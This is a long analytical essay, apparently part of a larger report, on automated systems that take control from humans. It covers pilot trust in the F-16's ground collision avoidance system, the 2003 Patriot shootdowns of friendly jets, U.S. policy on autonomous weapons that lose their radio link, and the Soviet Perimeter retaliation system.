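The engineers designed Auto-GCAS on the assumption that pilots would fly as they always had. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having the system would change the way they fly, and one said he had flown lower and more comfortably with it. If the 15 had been a random sample, the true share of such pilots could be from about 4 to 48 percent. They were also test pilots, whose job includes finding out how low they can fly before the system intervenes.

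Researchers who compared novice and experienced F-16 pilots found that both groups trusted the system equally, but the novices had more potential for complacency. The researchers measured attitudes, so the finding does not show that novices flew less carefully. It is still concerning because novices have less experience to fall back on if the system fails.

The chevrons could also tempt pilots to fly lower, so test pilots who develop new equipment generally wanted them off by default. Those who test equipment for combat units generally wanted them on, because a pilot who sees them can pull up before the system does. Ho and colleagues found in their first-year interviews that the chevrons could change how squadron pilots fly.

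By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and on operations for strafing, which involves diving at a target on the ground, firing the gun and pulling up. Lyons lists this among the signs of growing trust, but it is also close to what the sceptical test pilots had feared. The chevrons might make strafing safer by prompting pilots to pull up in time, or more dangerous by encouraging them to keep firing for longer. To find out, researchers would need to compare the heights at which pilots broke off their attacks with and without the chevrons.

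Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would compare how low pilots flew when some could see the chevrons and others could not. The interviews and surveys relied on what pilots said about their own flying. A pilot may not notice a gradual change in habits, or may not want to admit it to an interviewer who works with the Air Force.

A simple calculation shows how much more risk pilots would have to take to cancel the system's benefit. If it prevents a share p of the crashes that would otherwise happen, the number of crashes stays below its old level unless dangerous dives become more than

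1 / (1 − p)

times as frequent. At the 98 percent success rate that the Air Force Research Laboratory gives, they would have to become 50 times as frequent. At 78 percent, the lowest rate that would be consistent with 12 saves in 12 dangerous dives, they would have to become about 4.5 times as frequent.

Slightly bolder flying is therefore unlikely to make Auto-GCAS harmful on balance. But the calculation assumes that the system is on and works as well in the additional dives as in the others. A pilot used to flying lower is in more danger when the software disables itself because of bad data, or after moving to an older F-16 that lacks it.

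The researchers were also close to the programme. Skoog, NASA's project manager, co-authored the papers on test pilots and engineers. Lyons works for the laboratory that led the system's development, and the engineers used the field study's results to improve the system. These connections gave the team access to pilots and bases that outsiders would have struggled to get. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that relying on people from the programme may have made their results too positive. The researchers' warnings about overtrust are more credible because they wanted the system to succeed.

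### Avoiding other jets, and flying with robotic wingmen

The field researchers also asked 131 F-16 pilots (the number Lyons gives for the second year) and 35 F-22 pilots about two technologies they had not flown with. One was the companion system for avoiding other aircraft. The other was an autonomous wingman, an aircraft that would fly itself but follow general commands from the human leader of the formation. The pilots read a short description of each technology and named the biggest barrier to trusting it.

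Pilots mainly feared that the air collision system would keep them from getting close enough to other aircraft to train, inspect a damaged jet or fight. A pilot seldom has a reason to come within a second or two of hitting the ground, but fighters routinely fly close together in formation and in practice dogfights. F-22 pilots also worried that an automatic manoeuvre could put them at a disadvantage in combat.

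Pilots also doubted the system's reliability, partly because enemy or civilian aircraft would not be on the jets' data network. In close formation, an automatic turn away from one jet might lead into another. Still, many of these objections concerned faults that engineers could fix, and pilots saw value in the system as a last resort if it was highly reliable and rarely interfered.

After the interviews, most of the pilots had a chance to talk to an expert on the system. When the expert showed them a video of a successful test in which two jets passed close to each other at high speed, their trust rose almost immediately. The researchers report this only as an anecdote, but it is consistent with the effect of the student's rescue video.

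Objections to the autonomous wingman went further. The most common was that leading it would add to pilots' already heavy workload. Pilots also doubted its reliability and feared that it might collide with them or that an enemy might hack it. They were uneasy about having no human in the other cockpit to make decisions. They worried that the machine would choose wrongly in a difficult situation or fail to adapt to a new one, and they were unsure who would be accountable for what it did.

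Pilots who accepted an automatic fly-up still had reservations about an autonomous wingman, which would have more choices to make. Auto-GCAS performs one manoeuvre in one kind of emergency, so pilots can learn in advance what it will do. A wingman would have to assess situations it had not been programmed for. It was also only a concept at the time, so some of the pilots' unease may have come from not knowing how it would work.

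The pilots saw uses for a robotic wingman. It could carry extra weapons and sensors, jam missile batteries and attack targets too dangerous for a crewed jet. The researchers asked each pilot to name a barrier, so the answers show what worried the pilots but not how many would refuse to fly with a robotic wingman.

Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports on a more recent experiment about how pilots would supervise such machines. It concerned the "pull-down effect", in which one faulty part of a system lowers people's trust in all of it. Experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so one bad drone need not make them distrust the whole group.

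*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) addresses a crewed fighter whose tactical autopilot manoeuvres the jet while the pilot handles other combat tasks. The pilot must divide attention between those tasks and checking that the autopilot is flying safely. Auto-GCAS spares the pilot that work because it stays in the background until the jet is about to hit the ground.

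## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: protective fire that killed friendly aircrew

Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, is the closest parallel to Auto-GCAS among weapons. It protects its own side from threats that leave only seconds or minutes to act, and its crews must decide how far to trust a computer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both were unintended engagements, in which force is used against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

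A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that what happens next depends on which mode the operators have selected. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In both, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

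Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works lower, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. Crews began using the mode in combat in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, because people cannot work through every step of a ballistic missile engagement in time.

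### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The jet had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio request for an aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence, and it killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

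The Patriot software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles. They covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending towards its base met these criteria.

The identification system failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would not have helped if a power failure had disabled both modes.

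The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, not that the computer fired by itself.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that the battery was in semi-autonomous mode and needed human approval for each engagement. That fits the British finding that the crew launched the missile. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so their approval was a weak check. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. U.S. Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and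 rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, about 30 times as long as an alert pilot needs to begin a recovery. The argument that Auto-GCAS is needed because humans react too slowly therefore does not apply to this case. The crew had enough time but lacked the information they needed to decide well.

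### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so they could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lt. Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre coordinating the batteries, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected what it took to be a missile and concluded that it was under attack. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

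Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference had produced a false radar track and there was no ballistic missile. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the expected target, it switched on its own seeker, which found White's jet instead.

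In both accounts, people and software treated a track as a ballistic missile, but the accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered a launch. Hawley's is probably more accurate because his team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the events. The interference also explains how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary leaves unexplained. Neither account gives the total time the operators had.

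Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. He considered this unfair, because the evidence was much clearer in hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Who gave the computer authority to fire

Neither shootdown was a takeover started by the system itself, as a fly-up is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. Before the F/A-18 was hit, crews had enabled the automatic mode, and a human order then made the launchers available to it.

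If Hawley is right, the F/A-18 shootdown still came close to a system-invoked takeover. The tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The crews had given the computer general permission to fire at ballistic missiles, but nobody meant to fire at that moment.

F-16 pilots also accept takeovers in advance, by leaving Auto-GCAS on, but they accept only a single manoeuvre of their own aircraft. A Patriot crew that selects automatic mode accepts shots at whatever the software classifies as a ballistic missile.

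There appears to be no well-documented case of a fielded weapon taking firing authority from an operator who has not enabled it. Even Safeguard needed human approval before its computer took over the battle. Militaries keep much of their weapons' control software secret, so an exception could exist.

A crew can have formal control over a weapon but little control in practice. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not include the warnings. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This explains how the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, could call Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" although a crew had approved the Tornado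 shot.

### Defensive fire and the three F-16 requirements

The F-16 engineers required their system to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and to prevent collisions, in that order of priority. Patriot's record looks very different depending on which of these requirements it is judged by.

Auto-GCAS can often meet the requirement to "do no harm" because the ground is fixed and already mapped. Patriot has to classify a moving radar track, and an enemy may be trying to make that harder. A safety buffer can compensate for a small map error, but not for mistaking a jet for a missile.

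Patriot also handled missing information differently from Auto-GCAS, which stands down when it cannot verify its data. Patriot's software counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Missiles never reply, so a battery that held fire whenever it got no reply would be useless against them.

A needless Patriot shot can kill people who had no say in the decision to fire, a far greater harm than the few seconds a pilot loses to a needless fly-up. The operator's power to abort the missile is also a much weaker safeguard than the pilot's override, because the operator first has to realise that the classification was wrong.

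"Do not impede the mission" is one F-16 principle that might have worked in a missile battery. Auto-GCAS follows it by waiting until almost the last moment to act. Patriot crews learned to engage early, and the British board's finding suggests that waiting would have saved the Tornado.

Waiting is riskier in missile defence, however. An interceptor needs time to reach its target, and the Defense Science Board notes that in 2003 the coalition wanted to hit missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. The last safe moment to fire therefore depends on the threat, and a crew that has misidentified the threat will also misjudge how long it can wait.

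The mistakes also left the Army less protected. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. A ballistic missile often arrives before controllers can do that, so Hawley thinks the order ended Patriot's role in the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

**Prevent the loss.** Patriot did best on the requirement that the F-16 engineers ranked last. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the board judged the ninth probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board reasonably called the missile defence a substantial success, although even nine successes in nine attempts would be consistent, at 95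 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 72 percent.

The Army had in effect put stopping enemy missiles first. The board accepts that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic protocol and crews who trust it, but in 2003 Iraq fired only nine missiles over 30 days.

### Why accurate software can give mostly false alarms

The mismatch between a few missiles and a sky full of friendly aircraft matters because it determines how often an alarm is right. Suppose that a radar follows 1,000 tracks and only one is hostile. The software detects 99 percent of hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of friendly ones. It will almost certainly flag the hostile track, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 friendly tracks. The probability that any given alarm is right is

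(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. An operator who knows only that the software is "99 percent accurate" could easily believe that it is 99 percent.

Hostile tracks were even rarer in Iraq. The Defense Science Board compares the nine ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties, which it rounds to a ratio of 4,000 friendly to one enemy. At that ratio, only 2.4 percent of the same software's alarms would be correct. The board adds that up to about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to cause an accident.

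Patriot was far more accurate than the software in the example. Of the 11 engagements U.S. units carried out, nine, or about 82 percent, were against real missiles. The other two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate of roughly one mistaken engagement per 20,000 sorties over 41,000 sorties. To reduce the mistaken share to 1 percent with the same nine missiles, the rate would have to fall to about one per 450,000 sorties. These figures describe the software and crews together, because they leave out any false alarms on which crews held fire.

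Anti-radiation missiles are the most extreme case of this problem. None of the 11 engagements was against a real one. If Iraq fired none, every alarm for one was false, however good the software was. A crew that knew how unlikely such an attack was would have had more reason to doubt the symbol on its display.

A second alarm helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first alarm's. In the example with 1,000 tracks, a second independent alarm on the same track raises the probability that it is hostile from 9 to about 91 percent. The second alarm adds nothing if both come from the same mistake. The operators who shot down White treated the reports from two batteries and a command centre as corroboration, but the command centre had heard from the first battery before classifying the track, and both batteries used the same type of equipment.

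Scharre expects autonomous weapons to carry a risk of mass fratricide even if each one fails less often than a human-controlled weapon. His reason is that identical software can make the same mistake across a whole force, while people tend to make different ones.

The same arithmetic applies to Auto-GCAS, since very few dives would end in a crash. If F-16s had needless takeovers at the proposed civil limit, fewer than 1 percent of all takeovers would be justified, but pilots could tolerate that. A weapon that was right 9 percent of the time would be unacceptable in almost any airspace shared with friendly aircraft.

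### What has changed since

The Army first kept launchers on standby to prevent automatic shots. It then added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley wrote that the Army was slowly backing away from fully automatic mode after 25 years of experience.

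As a result of the British inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's equipment could fail. The Ministry of Defence was implementing the recommendations in 2004.

Training has changed less. By 2017 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, and crews practised questioning its classifications in situations like those of 2003. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In operational tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's authority to fire.

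Misidentification remains a problem in other U.S. forces. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected safely. Another missile missed a second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile, and that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us".

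The causes resembled those of 2003. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists several kinds of IFF fault and repeated losses of the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. A newer encrypted IFF mode had entered service by then, but the ship's displays sometimes did not show its returns.

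Pilots make these mistakes too. In March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. People first suspected a ground-based battery, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a report, which it does not confirm, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. On 4 December 2026, a U.S. F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it is not clear whether anything hit the jet.

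Friendly aircrew can therefore be killed even when a human makes the decision to fire. A fair test of automation would compare its mistakes with those of people facing the same threats with the same information, but the public record does not allow that comparison.

Armed forces also still need fast defence. CENTCOM (2026) announced that Iran fired seven ballistic missiles towards Kuwait and Bahrain on 5 June 2026, and that U.S. forces intercepted multiple missiles and drones that day. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed.

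## When the weapon's operator falls silent: lost radio links and the Soviet Perimeter system

The Patriot crews of 2003 were at their consoles and could have held fire. A weapon can also lose its operator if an enemy jams a drone's radio link or kills the commanders who would have given an order. Auto-GCAS engineers faced a similar problem with pilots who faint, and they let the software act alone. U.S. policy bars most drones that lose contact from choosing new targets, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system treated lost contact with the leadership as one of the conditions for launching nuclear missiles.

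### What a drone may do when its link fails

The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input once someone activates it.

The 2012 version had an explicit rule for lost links to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Developers had to design these weapons so that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

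If an operator selects one tank in a column and the drone's link then fails, this rule still allows the drone to attack that tank but not to switch to the next one, even if its software recognises both equally well. If the operator had selected the whole column, the drone could attack any tank in it, because an operator may select a specific group of targets. The 2023 version clarifies that a particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not.

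If the link fails, the weapon therefore has only the authority the operator had already granted. The operator can no longer add targets to its list, which can only get shorter.

Both the original Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and its 2023 version require a weapon to break off or get further input from its operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time its commander intended. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it must break off. The 2023 version extends this rule to attacks outside the intended area. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits of time and place.

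### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, omits the lost-link sentence, but its definitions cover most of what that sentence covered. A drone that started choosing its own targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode, and a weapon with such a mode generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service.

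The old sentence, however, set a design requirement, while the new definition covers weapons "intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. This difference matters for weapons whose software could do more than that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A setting that a commander could change may determine what such a weapon does after losing its link.

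Even in 2012 the rule allowed exceptions. A developer whose weapon broke it could seek approval from senior officials, and the deputy defense secretary could waive their review in cases of urgent need. According to the commentary site War on the Rocks, the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

It is also hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon has applied the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Developers may have avoided designs that would need senior approval, or officials may have classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous.

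### The exception for sudden and massed attacks

Some defensive weapons are allowed to select targets on their own without senior review. They must be defending against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for operators to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and its targets must be objects such as missiles or aircraft, not people. Patriot's automatic mode is one example.

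The 2012 version exempted a weapon only if it defended a crewed base from a fixed position or a crewed vehicle from on board. Scharre explains that this kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts networked weapons that defend a base or ship from another location, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. For uncrewed vehicles, the attack doesn't have to be sudden or massed.

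Unlike a sailor standing beside a gun, a remote supervisor needs a working radio link to stop the weapon. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A remote defensive weapon that kept firing after losing contact with its supervisor would therefore seem not to meet the definition. But the directive does not explicitly require such a weapon to stop, and stopping during an attack would leave the ship or base exposed.

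### The duty to minimise unintended engagements

One stated purpose of the directive is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough, but the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

Human Rights Watch also objects to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operator had not meant to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. The organisation fears that the Pentagon will no longer count indirect harm from a strike on the intended target. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the change probably matters less than Human Rights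 Watch suggests.

More importantly, the duty to minimise failures is limited. The Department of Defense explains that it means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not eliminating the risk by never firing. The F-16 engineers put "do no harm" ahead of everything else, whereas the directive requires harm to be weighed against the mission.

### Pressure to let silent weapons fight

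The lost-link rule lets an enemy with a jammer stop a drone from taking on new targets without shooting it down. According to War on the Rocks, autonomous weapons are becoming more important as U.S. forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Commanders who expect to lose their links will want weapons that can keep fighting without a link.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to review it every year and to update it within 90 days, a deadline that fell on 3 September, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Pentagon took action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves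 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. According to his office, he also raised with the defense secretary the danger that host countries might close their bases or airspace to U.S. forces after such an incident, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one. If lost contact gave a weapon more freedom to choose targets, an adversary could try to cause an incident by jamming it near civilians or allied troops. Under the lost-link rule, jamming can make a drone less useful but cannot make it attack a new target.

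### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners worried about a decapitating strike, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. By the early 1980s they expected that American missiles fired from submarines or West Germany would arrive within about ten minutes of launch. Perimeter was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could strike back even if nobody in Moscow survived to give the order.

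Most of what is publicly known about how it worked comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces who had worked on nuclear command links. He described the system in *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003) and in interviews for two later accounts, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), an article in Wired. In these accounts, the system worked in five steps:

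1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched the system on. In peacetime it lay mostly dormant.
2. A network of sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shocks, radiation and jumps in air pressure.
3. If the sensors registered explosions, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no further sign of attack came for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it assumed that someone was alive to decide, and shut down.
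4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The crew launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles that had survived.

The rockets were needed because a nuclear attack would have destroyed many of the cables and radio masts that normally carried orders. The United States also kept rockets with transmitters for this purpose from the 1960s until 1991. Perimeter differed in combining its rockets with sensors and a test for lost contact.

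### Did a human always have the last decision?

The command rockets are the best-documented part of the system. The Soviet government ordered work on the system in 1974, and rocket flight tests began in 1979. In November 1984 a command rocket in flight transmitted an order that launched an intercontinental missile from the Baikonur test site in Kazakhstan. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985. Bruce Blair, a former U.S. missile launch officer, made it widely known in the West through a 1993 article in The New York Times. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty.

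The crew's role is less certain because Russia has not released the design and former insiders contradict one another. Yarynich maintained that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it, and that Perimeter always left the final step to people.

John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officials and weapon designers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995). Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system, for use only in a crisis, that would launch the missiles automatically when its sensors detected light, radiation and pressure. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile design, recalled that the military leadership had rejected an automatic version.

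Yarynich's version is the most likely because it is the most detailed, he worked on the command links himself, and Surikov's memory of a rejected proposal supports it. Writers use the nickname "Dead Hand" for both the automatic proposal and the system that entered service, which may explain some of the confusion. But Korobushin held a senior post in the force that operated the missiles, and without the design documents nobody outside Russia can rule out an automatic mode.

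Whether Perimeter counts as a machine takeover depends on which account is correct. In Yarynich's, the machine transfers authority from one group of people to another. In Korobushin's, the machine makes the decision itself. That would make Perimeter a system-invoked takeover of lethal authority, although the leaders would have enabled it beforehand.

Even with a crew, the human decision might have been a weak safeguard. Thompson notes that the person on duty could have been a minister sent to the bunker during the crisis or a junior officer just out of the academy. That person would have known that the leadership had switched the system on, that the sensors reported explosions and that nobody in Moscow was answering. With no one to ask, a crew trained to follow a checklist would probably have followed it.

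Some officers do reject a machine's output. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, received a satellite alert of five approaching American missiles. He reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Petrov had a specific reason for doubt and superiors he could call, whereas a Perimeter crew might have had neither.

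### What silence proves

Silence was part of the trigger in Perimeter. Auto-GCAS does not use a pilot's silence as a signal. The possibility that a pilot will faint is a reason to build the system, but it does not trigger the takeover.

| | F-16 about to hit the ground | Drone with a lost link | Perimeter, once switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine detects | Terrain in the path of its predicted recovery | No signal from the operator | Nuclear explosions and no contact with the General Staff |
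| Effect of silence | None | No new targets | Launch authority passes to the bunker crew |
| Innocent or hostile causes of silence | An alert pilot who is about to pull up | Jamming, hills, faulty equipment | Sabotage, power failure, a single explosion |
| Cost of wrongly acting alone | A few seconds of flight | A strike on a target nobody chose | Nuclear war |

The cases also differ in how easily a machine can guess what the unresponsive human would want. Almost any pilot would want to avoid hitting the ground. A drone operator might have rejected a target for many reasons, such as a civilian car beside it, and the machine cannot tell from silence which targets the operator would have approved. The Soviet leaders at least gave an instruction in advance by switching Perimeter on, but they did so before knowing what kind of attack, if any, would come.

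Bayes' rule shows how much can be inferred from silence. In terms of odds, it is

odds(dead, given silence) = odds(dead) × P(silence if dead) / P(silence if alive)

Suppose that during a crisis the odds that an attack has killed the leadership are 1 to 1,000, and that links to living leaders fail 1 percent of the time. Dead leaders are always silent, so silence multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability that the leaders are dead to about 9 percent. If saboteurs or jammers have raised the failure rate to 50 percent, silence only doubles the odds, and the probability is 0.2 percent. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that the leaders are dead when an enemy can easily cut the links.

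If a weapon acts when it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can set it off by cutting the link. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system doesn't have this weakness, because it responds to the terrain ahead, which an enemy can't move, and not to the pilot's silence. An enemy might still corrupt the jet's navigation data.

Perimeter's designers guarded against this by requiring signs of nuclear explosions as well as lost links, since faking a nuclear blast is far harder than cutting a cable. But the two tests, like the reports from the two Patriot batteries, were not independent. A single explosion near Moscow, whether from an accident, an unauthorised launch or an attack by a third country, could have both set off the sensors and cut the links.

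The cost of a mistake determines how certain a machine should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that intervention is needed, B the loss that a justified intervention prevents and C the harm done by a needless one. Intervening is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C)

If a needless fly-up is a thousandth as bad as a crash, the F-16's software should take over when the probability of a crash is just 0.1 percent. A drone should attack only when it is at least 91 percent likely to have the right target, assuming that striking the wrong target is ten times as bad as missing the right one.

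Perimeter doesn't fit the formula well, because B is hard to find. Once an attack has destroyed the leadership and much of the country, retaliation saves few people at home unless it stops further attacks. If B is close to zero, launching is wrong even when the leaders really are dead, so no probability is high enough to justify it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention may prevent an attack, even though carrying it out would be wrong.

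### The case for Perimeter

If Perimeter had any value, it was in deterring an attack. An enemy who believes that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation has a reason to strike first, and expecting retaliation anyway removes that reason. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, which seriously weakens this argument. American planners could not be deterred by a system they did not know about, although they may have suspected that something like it existed.

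Yarynich thought Perimeter protected the world from a hasty decision by the Soviet leaders themselves, whether or not the enemy knew about it. Leaders who fear they will be dead in ten minutes are under pressure to launch on the first warning, which may be false, as it was in 1983. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether anything exploded, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died.

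Whether this made a mistaken nuclear war less likely overall depends on a comparison. Let f be the number of serious false alarms per year, q the chance that the leaders launch in response to one without Perimeter, and q′ the lower chance with it. If e is the yearly chance that Perimeter itself causes a mistaken launch, the system reduces the total risk when

f(q − q′) > e

If there were one serious false alarm every ten years, and Perimeter cut the chance of launching in response from 2 to 1 percent, it would have prevented an average of one mistaken launch per thousand years. To reduce the overall risk, it would have had to cause fewer than that itself. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but Perimeter could conceivably have met this condition. It was off most of the time and required explosions on Soviet soil, while a leader launching on warning needs only a convincing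 alarm.

Britain secures retaliation in another way. Its prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. A commander also has to infer from silence that the government is gone, but has time to look for other explanations because the submarine is hidden. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, which a second wave of attacks might have destroyed, so a Perimeter crew could not have waited as long.

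A duty crew that might refuse to launch makes a mistaken war less likely, but it also makes retaliation less certain, and the system was built to deter attack by making retaliation certain. If Yarynich was right that the Soviet leadership rejected the automatic version, it preferred some doubt about retaliation to a machine that could start a nuclear war alone.

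## Proposals for machines that take over only to hold fire

Several researchers have proposed letting machines take authority from humans to stop or divert an attack, but never to start one. This hold-fire takeover would be the opposite of Perimeter's power. On this view, the F-16 model applies to weapons only when the machine takes over to prevent a killing.

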